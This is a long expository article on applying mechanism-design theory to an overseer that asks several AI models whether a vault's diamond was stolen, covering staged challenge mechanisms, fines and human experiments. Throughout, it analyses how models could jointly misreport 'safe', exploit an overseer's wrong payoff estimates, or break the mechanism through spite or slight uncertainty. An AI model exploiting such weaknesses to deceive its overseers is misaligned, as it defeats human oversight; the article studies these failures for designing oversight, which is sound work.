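In 1992 Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima avoided the contest by accepting virtual implementation, which allows a small chance of a deliberate mistake. In a rough version for the vault, each model first reports its own preferences. With a small probability, the overseer lets that report alone settle a choice such as "keep" against "reject, plus 2", so a case A model does best to report truthfully. The models then report the state in, say, 100 rounds. Each round settles one hundredth of the decision, and the overseer fines whichever model first departs from what the initial reports implied.

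After a theft, a case A model gains 0.01 by changing one round's outcome from "reject" to "keep". A fine of 0.02 for being the first to lie exceeds that gain, so no model lies in round 1. Given that, no model wants to be the first to lie in round 2, and so on up to round 100.

So the fines can be tiny, but halving the fine doubles the number of rounds. The models also have to be very good at reasoning about each other, or training has to produce the same behavior. A model that doubts whether the others have ruled out lying in the early rounds has no firm basis for ruling it out in later ones. Training might eliminate the lies in the right order without explicit reasoning, though at each step the lie is worse by only about 0.01. In a 1994 design, Abreu and Matsushima also removed the small chance of a wrong outcome, but this relies on agents discarding even messages that are never better than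 another message and only sometimes worse.

Chen and colleagues assume less about how the agents reason. In their mechanism, each agent sends two reports, one on its own preferences and one on everybody's. For a case A model, the first report is how much it values keeping the plan, 3 or 1, and the second amounts to "safe" or "stolen". The overseer picks two of the models at random. If their second reports agree and the first report of the one chosen as challenger is consistent with them, the overseer carries out the target outcome. If that first report contradicts the agreed state and a test pair exists, it counts as a challenge. The overseer then nearly always carries out the challenger's test outcome, such as "reject, plus 2". The rest of the time, it uses a lottery that leaves either model worse off if it lies in its first report.

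Fines link the two kinds of report. When two models' second reports disagree about the preferences of one of them, the overseer checks that model's first report. If it matches the other model's second report, the model that contradicted itself pays the other a fine. If it doesn't match, both pay the overseer.

Suppose the diamond is gone and every model's second report is "safe". A model that truthfully reports its value as 1 thereby challenges those reports, and it does so because the challenge replaces an outcome worth 1 with one worth about 2. Once first reports are truthful, the other models can earn the fine by making their second reports match, so they all report "stolen" and no model has anything left to challenge. The proof also covers agents that randomise. A false first report can survive only if it never changes the decision, because telling the truth in the first report is strictly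 better whenever there is some chance of a disagreement or a challenge.

This requires only that the models respond well to what the others actually do, with or without randomising. The drawback is that the fines must exceed the largest difference the decision could make to any agent, so a cap on rewards is again a problem if a model has a very large stake in the plan. The version with tiny fines requires the rule to be monotonic without any payments. The vault rule isn't monotonic in that sense when the models are case A, because between "keep" and "reject" alone they prefer "keep" in both states. That theorem therefore does not settle whether tiny fines would be enough for them.

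Nash equilibrium also assumes that each agent correctly predicts how the others will play. Models from different developers, working on the same vault for the first time, might not do this, though models trained together might. A message is **rationalizable** if it is a best response to some belief about the others' messages, where those messages are also best responses to some belief, and so on. Xiong studies when a designer can get the target outcome from *every* combination of rationalizable messages, even if the agents predict each other incorrectly.

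An earlier result by Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Olivier Tercieux showed that this requires a strict form of monotonicity, in which the dissenter's outcome must be strictly worse for it if the others are telling the truth. The offers in case A meet this requirement. They also showed that the condition is sufficient, but only under extra assumptions, one being that different states always have different targets. The two-state vault satisfies this assumption, but a more realistic vault would not, because a diamond can be safe in many different states that all call for the same decision. Xiong removes the extra assumptions and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for three or more agents.

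However, the mechanism that Xiong takes from the earlier paper again uses numbers. A lone dissenter names an outcome *y* and a positive whole number *n*, and the designer carries out *y* with probability (*n* − 1)/*n* and something less attractive with probability 1/*n*. A higher *n* always improves the dissenter's odds, so no choice of *n* is best, and a message that is never a best response cannot be rationalizable. A real model would probably write a very large number and stick with it. Rationalizability assumes less about what models know about one another, but this mechanism still relies on their refusing to settle for an outcome that is nearly the best available.

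### When the overseer does not know what the models want

Every mechanism so far relies on the overseer knowing the models' preferences in each state. Suppose it runs Maskin's rules believing that keeping the plan is worth 3 to model 1 if the diamond is safe, when it is actually worth 1.5. All three models truthfully report "safe". The rules then let model 1 claim "reject, plus 3", because the overseer believes this is worth no more to model 1 than keeping the plan. Model 1 makes the claim because it is actually worth twice as much. The overseer's error therefore makes a rule meant to protect against lies reward model 1 for disrupting honest reports.

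Two recent results on AI agents exploit differences between the agents' interests. One requires the overseer to know more about those interests than the other does.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider two agents that both observe a state θ, now a number, and each choose an action, *a*₁ or *a*₂. The human wants both actions to equal θ and loses (*a*₁ − θ)² + (*a*₂ − θ)². Agent *i* has a bias *bᵢ* that the human cannot see, and left alone it would choose θ + *bᵢ*. The human does know the function *f* that relates the two biases, *b*₂ = *f*(*b*₁). This function is continuous and decreasing, with *f*(0) = 0, so if one agent's bias is positive, the other's is negative.

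The human pays each agent according to the gap between the actions, *D* = *a*₂ − *a*₁, and never needs to observe θ. For each η > 0, Bergemann and colleagues construct a pair of reward schedules from the curve, and their Proposition 8 shows that there is then exactly one Nash equilibrium for every state and every pair of biases on the curve:

*a*₁ = θ − (η/2)(*b*₂ − *b*₁)  and  *a*₂ = θ + (η/2)(*b*₂ − *b*₁)

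The human's loss is (η²/2)(*b*₂ − *b*₁)², which the human can make as small as it likes by choosing a small η.

The gap in equilibrium is η(*b*₂ − *b*₁), so it gives the difference between the biases. That difference and the curve together determine both biases. The schedules are shaped so that each agent's marginal reward cancels its own bias. The whole procedure takes a single simultaneous move.

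A simple case is *f*(*b*₁) = −*b*₁, where the biases are equal and opposite. With η = 0.1, each agent's reward schedule is −4.5*D*², a plain penalty for disagreeing. If the biases are 1 and −1, the agents choose θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1, and the loss is 0.02, compared with 2 without the rewards. Rewarding two models for agreeing failed in the first mechanism of this kind because they could agree on anything. Here the agents have their own reasons to stay near θ, and their biases pull them in opposite directions around it. Agents that cared only about reward would be indifferent between all pairs of identical actions.

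If the overseer has the wrong curve, the result can be far from ideal while appearing close to it. If the penalty is the same but the biases are really 1 and 0, the agents choose θ + 0.55 and θ + 0.45, and a smaller η only brings both closer to θ + 0.5. The overseer would see the gap of 0.1, infer biases of 0.5 and −0.5, and think the actions nearly perfect. If both biases are 1, the agents agree exactly and are both wrong by 1. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on any curve. They say that in that case the human could no longer design the schedule to reach the ideal outcome, and how best to couple the rewards is an open problem.

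Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, need much less knowledge of individual biases. A user must choose an action *a* whose value depends on an unknown state *y*, and can talk to *k* AI models that know more about it. Model *i* has its own utility *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) and wants to influence the choice. The assumption is that the user's utility *u* lies close to the **convex hull** of the models' utilities, meaning that some weighted average of them comes close to it. There must be weights *wᵢ* ≥ 0 that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

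|Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

In one of their examples, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which wants good treatment but also favours one company's drugs. The favouritism cancels in the average.

Each model commits to a rule for conducting conversations, and the user sees the rules before the conversations begin. If a perfectly aligned model could have taught the user the best action, then in every Nash equilibrium among the actual models the user does at most 2ε worse than with that aligned model. To see why, suppose one of the models switched to the rule that the aligned model would use. The user would then act in the same way whichever model had switched. In equilibrium no model gains by this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either. That average is nearly the user's own utility, so the user would gain almost nothing from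 the switch and must already be doing nearly as well as with the aligned model.

Suppose that in the vault, keeping the plan is worth ½ to the overseer if the diamond is safe and −½ if it is stolen. A case A model values keeping the plan at 3 if the diamond is safe and 1 if it is stolen, and a second model loses 2 whenever the overseer keeps the plan. The equal-weighted average of the two models' values matches the overseer's. One of the models then has a reason to reveal the truth without being paid. If the overseer would keep the plan when told nothing, the second model gains by revealing thefts. If the overseer would reject it, the case A model gains by revealing that the diamond is safe.

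Three case A models do not meet the condition, because any weighted average of their utilities puts a positive value on keeping the plan after a theft. All three may therefore prefer not to report the theft. Maskin's mechanism could use payments to get them to report it, but only if the overseer knew the payoffs. Here the weights appear only in the proof, so the overseer does not have to know them or which model has which bias, but does have to know, or hope, that suitable weights exist.

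Collina and colleagues tested whether the biases of imperfectly aligned models average out. They prompted a language model to score 1,000 ethical scenarios in the role of an ordinary person, and used 100 rewordings of that prompt to stand in for imperfectly aligned models. The best non-negative combination of the 100 matched the original prompt's scores with about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording. In a similar test against people's average film ratings, the best combination cut the error by about 75%, but the plain average did worse than the best single model. These results are decent evidence that imperfect copies of one target scatter around it. They are weaker evidence about models with something to gain from misreporting, because the utilities came from asking the models for ratings, and a case B model would have reason to rate as though it were case A. A leaning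 shared by all the models would not average out.

The harder requirement to meet in the vault is that the user must know the models' conversation rules, meaning how each model's answers depend on the facts. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn these rules indirectly, from how a product has responded in the past. A variant in which the user evaluates all the models and then picks one has the same requirement, because the user must work out how useful each model would be. But an overseer who can never check for undetectable thefts has no record of how the models answer when one has happened. It would see the same past answers from a direct translator and a human simulator.

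## Reports that other models can challenge, in stages

Case B models value the plan at 1 if the diamond is safe and at 3 if it is stolen. If the overseer can assume only that they play a Nash equilibrium, it cannot fully implement the vault rule. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, have agents move in turn and assume slightly more about them, namely that no agent believes a threat that another would not want to carry out when the time came. With these changes, the overseer can fully implement the vault rule in case B.

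### Announce, challenge, test

Their basic design has three stages:

1. Agent 1 announces the state.
2. Agent 2 either agrees, and the designer carries out the target outcome for the announced state, or challenges.
3. After a challenge, agent 1 chooses between two outcomes whose order in its ranking depends on the state.

The two outcomes in stage 3 are a test pair, but Moore and Repullo have more freedom in choosing them than Maskin had. In a one-stage mechanism, one of the two has to be the target outcome, because a model must prefer the offer to the outcome of the lie. By stage 3 the target outcome is no longer available, so the designer can use a reversal anywhere in the agent's ranking.

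Case B models have one. If a case B model can choose between "reject" and "keep, minus 2", it picks "reject" when the diamond is safe, because keeping would give it 1 − 2 = −1. When the diamond is stolen, it picks "keep, minus 2", which gives it 3 − 2 = 1. Acting on this choice would still give the wrong decision in both states. But in the staged mechanism the overseer uses the choice only as a threat, and no model has to make it if the threat works.

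To see whether it works, we need a solution concept for games with stages. A strategy in such a game specifies what an agent would do at every point where it might have to move, including points that the agents never reach. A subgame is the rest of the game from some point on. A **subgame-perfect equilibrium**, a concept Moore and Repullo take from Reinhard Selten, is a combination of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, reached or not. We can find one by starting at the last stage, working out what the agent there would do, and then moving back one stage at a time.

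### Case B, solved backwards

The mechanism uses two case B models. Model 1 announces "safe" or "stolen". If model 2 does not challenge the announcement, the overseer keeps the plan after "safe" and rejects it after "stolen". If model 2 challenges, model 1 loses 10 and chooses between "reject" and "keep, minus 2", and the overseer carries out the choice. The overseer interprets "reject" as a sign that the diamond is safe and "keep, minus 2" as a sign that it is gone. Model 2 gains 10 if this inference contradicts the announcement and loses 10 if it doesn't.

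Model 1 pays the fine of 10 whichever option it picks in the last stage, so the fine does not affect that choice. Whatever it announced earlier, it picks "reject" if the diamond is safe and "keep, minus 2" if the diamond is stolen. Model 2 can predict this, and model 1 can predict what model 2 will do.

| Diamond | Model 1 announces | Model 1's choice if challenged | Model 2 gets by challenging | Model 2 gets by agreeing | Challenge? | Model 1 ends with |
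|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "safe" | reject | 0 − 10 = −10 | 1 | no | 1 |
| Safe | "stolen" | reject | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | yes | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Stolen | "safe" | keep, minus 2 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 | yes | 3 − 2 − 10 = −9 |
| Stolen | "stolen" | keep, minus 2 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 0 | no | 0 |

If the diamond is safe, model 1 gets 1 by telling the truth and −10 by lying. If it is stolen, model 1 gets 0 by telling the truth and −9 by lying. So model 1 tells the truth in both states, model 2 doesn't challenge, and the overseer makes the right decision without anyone paying a fine. Since every comparison in the table is strict, there is no other subgame-perfect equilibrium. Both models would be better off if model 1 lied after a theft and model 2 didn't challenge, but model 2 gains 10 by challenging the lie.

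The false report is still a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the diamond is gone, model 1 announces "safe", and its strategy is to pick "reject" if challenged. A challenge would then cost model 2 the fine as well as the plan, so it agrees, and both models get 3. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. These are the strategies the two models follow when the diamond really is safe, and Maskin's proof implies that they must remain a Nash equilibrium after a theft. Subgame perfection rules them out because model 1 would not go through with its threat. Once challenged, it would be choosing between −10 and −9. (A model that could bind itself in advance to choose −10 would defeat the mechanism.)

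The overseer only looks at which option model 1 picks, so it never has to assess an argument, as it would in a debate between models. Model 2 doesn't need any particular attitude to the theft. It could care only about reward, as long as it knows what happened to the diamond and has less than 10 at stake in the decision.

The fine on a failed challenge matters most in the last row of the table. After a theft, model 2 gains 3 if the plan is kept, and falsely challenging a truthful report of "stolen" would keep it. The fine therefore has to exceed 3.

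A challenge leads to the wrong decision in either state, which is worrying if the models sometimes make mistakes. The overseer can make this much less likely by scaling down the test. After a challenge, it could offer model 1 a choice between certain rejection and a lottery, priced at 0.02, that keeps the plan with probability 1 in 100. The lottery is worth 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 if the diamond is safe and 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 if it is stolen, so the choice still reveals the state, and the fines of 10 still deter lies and false challenges. Unlike in virtual implementation, the overseer risks keeping a bad plan only after a challenge. But as with the small lottery in case A, training might be too noisy to pick up a gain of 0.01.

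### How far the result extends

Moore and Repullo's general theorems concern what they call economic environments. These have at least one divisible good, such as money, that every agent wants more of, and between any two states, some agent's ranking of some pair of outcomes must reverse. With three or more agents, a designer in such an environment can fully implement any rule that assigns one outcome to each state, monotonic or not, in at most three stages. The same can hold with two agents if the designer can destroy enough of the good, because the designer can then impose a bad outcome when the agents disagree.

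Staged mechanisms can do much more than one-stage mechanisms. Suppose a town wants to build a bridge and charge each household according to how much it values the bridge. If one household's valuation rises from 1 to 100 while the others stay at 1, the old outcome has only become more attractive to that household. In a one-stage mechanism, Maskin monotonicity then requires the outcome to stay the same, so the town cannot charge the household more. Staged mechanisms remove this restriction, both here and for a plan that becomes more attractive when the diamond is stolen.

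The mechanisms in the general proofs are much less appealing than the one for the vault. Agents move simultaneously at each stage, and some disputes again go to whoever names the highest number. Moore and Repullo say they present these mechanisms to show "what is possible, not what is realistic". The vault mechanism follows a simpler design of theirs, for agents whose utility is the value of the decision plus a payment. It needs no number contest, but it does need a limit on the agents' stakes, so that some fine is large enough. For each agent in this design, only one other agent needs to know its preferences. An overseer with ten models would therefore need only one case B model and one other model that knows what happened to the diamond.

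They also prove that some preference reversal is indispensable. Let *a* be the target outcome in state *s* but not in *s*′. If a staged mechanism fully implements the rule, there must be a finite chain of outcomes that starts at *a* and ends with a test pair *x*, *y*. At each step *k* before the test pair, some agent *j* has no wish to move along the chain in state *s*,

*uⱼ*(*aₖ*, *s*) ≥ *uⱼ*(*aₖ₊₁*, *s*)

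and at the end some agent *i* has preferences that reverse:

*uᵢ*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*y*, *s*)  and  *uᵢ*(*y*, *s*′) > *uᵢ*(*x*, *s*′)

Maskin monotonicity is the special case in which *x* is *a* itself. In the vault, let *s* be safe and *s*′ stolen. The chain starts with "keep", the outcome of a truthful "safe" report. The next outcome follows a failed challenge, when the overseer rejects the plan and both models lose 10. Model 2 prefers "keep" if the diamond is safe, so it doesn't challenge. The last outcome is "keep, minus 2", which follows a successful challenge. Model 1 likes this less than "reject" if the diamond is safe and more if it is stolen, and this reversal defeats the false report.

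Abreu and Sen (1990), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, found a condition that is necessary and almost sufficient. Moore and Repullo, who describe an earlier version, explain that it strengthens theirs mainly by adding a requirement about the agents along the chain. In state *s*′, the agent at each step before the test pair must not already have its favourite among all the outcomes the mechanism can produce, because an agent that does will not disturb the lie. If the overseer could only keep or reject, "keep" would be the favourite of both case B models after a theft, and model 2 would have no reason to challenge. The reward of 10 gives model 2 an outcome it prefers to "keep". With three or more agents, Abreu and Sen's condition is also sufficient if no veto power holds. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, later closed the remaining gap between necessary and sufficient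 conditions for groups of that size.

### When the test does not reveal the theft

Case C models have no test pair, because keeping the plan is worth 2 to them whether or not the diamond is there. Suppose the overseer runs the same mechanism on two of them. If the overseer sets the price of keeping the plan at 2.1, a challenged model 1 always picks "reject". A challenge to "safe" then always fails and a challenge to "stolen" always succeeds, so model 1 announces "safe" in both states. If the price is 1.9, model 1 always picks "keep", and by the same reasoning it announces "stolen" in both states. At exactly 2, model 1 is indifferent. It could then use its choice to reveal the truth, but it would lose nothing by ignoring the truth, so full implementation fails there too.

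Even with case B models, the overseer needs to know roughly how much the plan is worth to model 1. The price of keeping the plan must lie between the plan's two values, as 2 lies between 1 and 3. Suppose keeping the plan after a theft is really worth only 1.5 to model 1. Then "keep, minus 2" is worth −0.5, and model 1 picks "reject" even though the diamond is gone. The overseer takes this as evidence that the diamond is safe. Model 2 would therefore be fined for challenging the false "safe", so it agrees, and model 1 gets 1.5. If model 1 told the truth instead, model 2 could challenge it, win the 10, and leave model 1 with −10, so model 1 has reason to lie.

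A price of 1.25 would fix the test, but the overseer could not learn from the models' behaviour that it should change the price. It would see an unchallenged report of "safe" every time, just as it would if nobody had ever stolen a diamond.

Mistaking a case A model for a case B model is worse. In the test, a case A model picks "keep, minus 2" when the diamond is safe and "reject" when it is gone. Its announcements are then reversed in equilibrium, so the overseer rejects every good plan and keeps every bad one. A better test would not help, because no mechanism can tell the two types apart.

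### Staged mechanisms with human players

Economists have tested three-stage mechanisms on people, with a buyer in the position of model 1, a seller in the position of model 2, and the value of a good as the state. In the experiments in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), the seller first chose how much effort to put into the good, and more effort made it more valuable to the buyer. Both knew the value, but no court could verify it. The buyer announced a value, which set the price. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine and received a counter-offer, priced so that accepting it would reveal a lie. For example, a buyer who had announced 100 for a good worth 200 might get an offer at 105. If the buyer accepted, the seller received a reward. If the buyer refused, there was no trade and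 the seller paid a fine too.

A buyer who has lied and cares only about money should always accept the counter-offer. But in the 2014 version of the study, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, buyers rejected about 80% of counter-offers. Buyers typically understated the value slightly, and sellers seldom challenged them because they expected a rejection. When the pairs could choose whether to use the mechanism, most opted out.

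Fehr and colleagues attribute the rejections to retaliation. Random mistakes would not explain them, because buyers who chose at random would also have accepted offers that they should have refused. Two weeks before the experiment, the participants filled in a questionnaire about their inclination to repay unkindness, and buyers who scored high on it were significantly more willing to tell small lies. These buyers knew that they would retaliate if challenged, and probably expected the sellers to anticipate this.

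Large fines make retaliation cheap relative to the damage it does. The online appendix to the 2021 article gives the calculation. Let *v* be the true value of the good, *p* the counter-offer price, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ the fines on the buyer and the seller. The buyer has already paid *F*₁ when the counter-offer arrives. By refusing it, the buyer gives up *v* − *p*. The seller loses the price and the buyer's fine, which it would have received, and pays its own fine as well. A fully aggrieved buyer refuses if the amount it would pay to take one unit from the seller is greater than

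(*v* − *p*) / (*p* + *F*₁ + *F*₂)

Larger fines increase the denominator, so weaker resentment is enough. Smaller lies reduce the numerator because they require a counter-offer close to the true value.

In the vault example, if model 1 is challenged after a theft and picks "reject", it gives up 1 unit of payoff. Model 2 then gets −10 instead of 13, a loss of 23. Model 1 would therefore retaliate if it were willing to give up more than 1/23 of a unit, or about 0.04, for each unit of harm to model 2. Lowering the fines to 4 would raise this threshold to 1/11, or about 0.09. Moore and Repullo's theory sets no upper limit on the fine, and a cautious designer would be tempted to set it high. This would be a mistake with a model that is even slightly spiteful, because a higher fine lets it do more harm for the same sacrifice.

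The mechanism still worked poorly in a treatment with much lower fines. Buyers refused 65% of the counter-offers that followed small lies, and only 34.5% of all announcements were truthful. Some buyers reported the lowest possible value, apparently because they expected a challenge whatever they said and wanted the cheapest counter-offer. In another treatment, Fehr and colleagues gave buyers a stronger incentive to be truthful. Buyers told fewer small lies and sellers challenged them more often, but many buyers still refused the counter-offers. In each treatment, only about 35% of pairs kept the mechanism when they could opt out.

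In the 2021 article, Fehr and colleagues also present a redesigned mechanism and report high rates of truth-telling with it. The mechanism is meant to make sellers feel aggrieved when they ought to challenge, so that their resentment makes them more likely to do so. A designer has to know a good deal about how the players react emotionally to build such a mechanism.

### Truthful players who expected to lose by it

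Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), set the payments so that retaliation would be expensive. A buyer had to give up 0.60 to take 1 from the seller. The main experiment had 348 students in Melbourne, who traded a good worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The price was half the announced value, the fines were 25, and the counter-offer was at 75 after an announcement of 70 and at 25 after an announcement of 20. In the rounds where both sides knew the value for certain, the last two stages went almost exactly as they should:

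| What the players did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Sellers challenged a false "20" | 93.4% |
| Sellers challenged a truthful announcement | under 5% |
| Buyers accepted the counter-offer after a lie | over 90% |
| Buyers announced "20" when the value was 70 | 30.8% |

Almost a third of the announcements about a valuable good were lies, although the sellers nearly always caught them. The rate of lying fell a little with practice and then stayed near 25%.

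The buyers' expectations explain this. Aghion and colleagues ran further sessions with 90 people and paid them for accurate estimates of how often sellers would challenge. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge 30.4% of truthful announcements of "70" and 58.7% of lies, but the real figures were 9.1% and 85.0%. A truthful buyer earned 35 if the seller agreed and lost 25 if the seller challenged. A lying buyer earned 60 without a challenge and could still get 20 after one. At the average beliefs, the expected payoff was about 17 for honesty and 37 for lying, compared with about 30 and 26 at the real rates.

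In 72.7% of the cases where buyers told the truth, their stated beliefs implied that they would have earned more by lying. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore came from the buyers' own dislike of lying, so the rate of truthful announcements overstates the effect of the incentives.

Buyers who always lied also had no chance to correct their beliefs, because they never saw how sellers treated an honest announcement. In the longer sessions, about a quarter of the buyers lied in every one of the last ten rounds, and they accounted for almost two thirds of all the lies. A model in training could get stuck in the same way. If it always announces "safe" after a theft and takes the fine, it never learns what happens when it announces "stolen", unless training makes it try other answers.

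Lying became less common when Aghion and colleagues stopped sellers from challenging announcements of "70". A buyer could then be honest about a valuable good without any risk, and the rate of lying fell by 15.6 percentage points. In sessions where players had some practice before they came to these rules, the rate was down to 7.1%. Slight uncertainty about the value made lying more common again. The overseer of the vault can make the same change by allowing challenges only to "safe". The overseer loses nothing by this, because a case B model never gains by falsely announcing "stolen". Moore and Repullo's opening example already has this form. The change also means that any fine above 1 is enough, where the original version needed more than 3, because model 2 can no longer rescue a bad plan by challenging a truthful "stolen". With a fine of 2, model 1 would have to be willing to give up 1/7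 of a unit for each unit of harm before it retaliated.

More stages would probably make matters worse, at least with people. Aghion and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas on a staged form of the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism. Versions with 8 and 12 stages gave people the right incentives at every stage but performed worse than a 4-stage version that did not. Elena Katok, Sefton and Yavas concluded in a 2002 study that people reason backwards through only a few steps.

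Models may be better at backward reasoning than students, and they need not be spiteful. But model 1 is useful only if it cares about more than its reward, so an overseer cannot assume that it is indifferent to what happens to its challenger. The last stage is also difficult to train for. If the mechanism works, model 2 never challenges, so model 1 gets no practice at the choice that the threat depends on. An overseer could start some challenges itself to provide that practice, but each one would risk keeping a plan that lost the diamond.

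## When the models are not quite sure of the fact

In the staged mechanism for case B, model 2 challenges a false "safe" because it is certain that the diamond is gone and that model 1 knows this. Real models may be unsure of both. One may have misread a sensor log, or the log may be ambiguous. Many staged mechanisms that work when the models are certain work much less well when the models are only 99% certain.

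### Why a challenger backs down

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows this with a buyer and a seller of a good. The good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The designer can't observe the quality, but wants the buyer to pay exactly what the good is worth.

The buyer announces the quality. After "high", the buyer pays 14. After "low", the buyer pays 10 unless the seller challenges. If she does, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 too, and a coin flip decides who gets the good.

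When both of them know the quality, the mechanism works:

| True value | Buyer announces | Buyer's payoff if challenged | Seller's payoff | Buyer ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | "high" | no challenge possible | 14 | 0 |
| 14 | "low" | accept −1, refuse −2 | challenge 15, agree 10 | −1 |
| 10 | "low" | accept −5, refuse −4 | challenge −4, agree 10 | 0 |
| 10 | "high" | no challenge possible | 14 | −4 |

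The designer's rule is not Maskin monotonic. If the good's quality rises, paying 10 for it only becomes more attractive to the buyer, just as keeping the plan becomes more attractive to a case B model after a theft.

Now suppose that the buyer and seller each see only a private signal of the quality. The seller's signal alone is wrong with probability ε, the buyer's alone is wrong with probability ε²/2, and both are wrong with probability ε²/2. If ε is 1%, the seller's signal alone is wrong once in 100 cases and the buyer's alone once in 20,000. When the signals differ, and the two qualities were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 200 to 1 that the buyer's signal is correct.

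If the buyer always told the truth, a seller who saw a high signal and heard "low" would conclude that her own signal was wrong and would not challenge the announcement. But a buyer who expects this can announce "low" after a high signal and pay 10 for a good worth 14, so telling the truth is not an equilibrium. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because the seller's doubt depends on how accurate the two signals are relative to each other. At a tenth of the error rate, the odds that her signal is the wrong one are 2,000 to 1.

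Aghion and colleagues also prove that no series of randomised equilibria approaches truthful announcements and reliable challenges as ε shrinks. They leave open whether equilibria with some lying can still produce outcomes close to the target.

### Rare thefts and false alarms

The vault example has an equilibrium of that kind. Suppose there are two case B models, the fines and rewards are still 10, and the overseer allows challenges only to "safe". Model 1 is wrong about the diamond once in 10,000 cases and model 2 once in 100, and their errors are independent.

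Suppose model 2 has seen signs of a theft but model 1 announces "safe". If the diamond is safe, a challenge leaves model 2 worse off by 11, because it pays the fine and loses a plan worth 1. If the diamond is gone and model 1 lied, a challenge gains model 2 10. Model 2 should therefore challenge only if it assigns a probability below 10/21, or about 48%, to the diamond being safe. If model 1 always told the truth and thefts happened in half of all cases, the probability that the diamond is safe would be 99%.

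So model 1 can afford to lie occasionally. In equilibrium it lies just often enough to make model 2 indifferent, and model 2 challenges about a quarter of the announcements that contradict its own signal. How often model 1 lies depends heavily on how common thefts are:

| Thefts | Share of thefts that model 1 reports as "safe" |
|---|---|
| 1 case in 2 | about 1% |
| 1 case in 10 | about 10% |
| 1 case in 100 | all |

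In the last row, thefts are as rare as model 2's false alarms. Even if model 1 always reports "safe", a model 2 that has seen signs of a theft considers the diamond as likely to be there as not, so it never challenges. Every lie in the table leads to the wrong decision, whether or not model 2 challenges it.

The overseer can reduce the lying by paying more for successful challenges. If thefts happen in 1 case in 100, raising the reward from 10 to 110 would cut the share of lies to about 10%. Raising the fine for failed challenges at the same time would cancel most of the benefit. But to choose the reward, the overseer needs two rates it can't observe: how often undetectable thefts happen and how often model 2 raises a false alarm.

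### How the bad equilibrium comes back

The second example in the 2012 paper uses the same mechanism with a different pattern of errors. The probability that a given player is the only one to get a wrong signal is ε/2 when the quality is low, but only ε²/3 when it is high. If the signals differ, the low one is therefore almost certainly right, whoever received it.

There is then an equilibrium in which the buyer announces "low" whatever his signal, the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse the offer if she did. It survives because the buyer would take a challenge as a sign that the seller had seen a low signal, and would conclude that the good was worth only 10. At that value, refusing costs him 4 and accepting costs him 5, so he refuses. The seller expects this, and prefers a sure 10 to a challenge that would leave her with about −2 at best. When his signal is high, the buyer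 pays 10 for a good that is nearly always worth 14, and this stays true as ε goes to zero.

This is a **sequential equilibrium**, which specifies beliefs as well as strategies. Every choice must be optimal given the beliefs, including choices at points the players never reach. The beliefs at those points must be the limit of what players would believe if they occasionally made mistakes, as those mistakes become rarer. The definition does not restrict which mistakes are more likely, so the buyer may believe that a challenge nearly always comes from a seller with a low signal.

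In the vault example, model 1 would announce "safe" every time and model 2 would never challenge. If model 2 did challenge, model 1 would conclude that the diamond was there after all and pick "reject", so model 2 would lose 10. For this to happen, the models need only raise false alarms much more often than they miss thefts, which might well be true of models trained to watch for tampering.

The buyer's belief is rather perverse, though. Given how he responds, a mistaken challenge costs the seller about 12 after a high signal and 14 after a low one, so one would expect the mistake more often after a high signal. An overseer could also break this equilibrium by challenging some "safe" announcements at random, without letting model 1 see who made the challenge. If model 2 never challenged, every challenge would come from the overseer and give model 1 no information about the diamond. After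 a theft, model 1 would then rely on its own signal and pick "keep, minus 2", so model 2 would gain by challenging. However, the overseer would sometimes fine an honest model and reject a good plan.

### What the theorems say

Aghion and colleagues prove that every such mechanism has this weakness. Suppose that a staged mechanism fully implements a rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium under common knowledge, and that the rule is not Maskin monotonic. Then some series of ever smaller errors in the agents' information has a matching series of sequential equilibria whose outcomes do not approach the target in at least one state. The theorem covers mechanisms with finitely many stages and messages. An extension allows countably many messages, so it also applies to the number contests.

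In the vault example, the false answer "safe" was already a Nash equilibrium, and subgame perfection ruled it out only because model 1 would not carry out its threat to pick "reject". If model 1 has even the slightest doubt about the fact, an unexpected challenge can convince it that the diamond is safe, and it then prefers to pick "reject".

The errors in the theorem are small in a strict sense. Every agent assigns a probability close to 1 to the same state, believes with similar probability that every other agent does too, and so on. The agents' preferences in each state don't change, and no agent starts to prefer particular messages for their own sake.

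Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, had found a similar problem in mechanisms without stages. They studied **undominated Nash equilibrium**, in which no agent uses a message when another is never worse and sometimes better. Put in terms of the vault, their example has a third possible decision, postponing the plan. Model 1 always ranks rejecting first, keeping second and postponing last. Model 2 always ranks keeping first, but prefers postponing to rejecting if the diamond is safe and rejecting to postponing if it is stolen. Model 1 picks the row and model 2 the column:

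| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | keep | keep |
| **Bottom** | postpone | reject |

If the diamond is safe, the only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, and the overseer keeps the plan. If it is stolen, Top and Left is still an equilibrium, but so is Bottom and Right, which leads to "reject". If model 2 is certain of the theft, it has no reason to choose Left, because Right gives the same decision when the other model chooses Top and a better one when it chooses Bottom. This rules out Top and Left, so only the correct equilibrium, Bottom and Right, remains.

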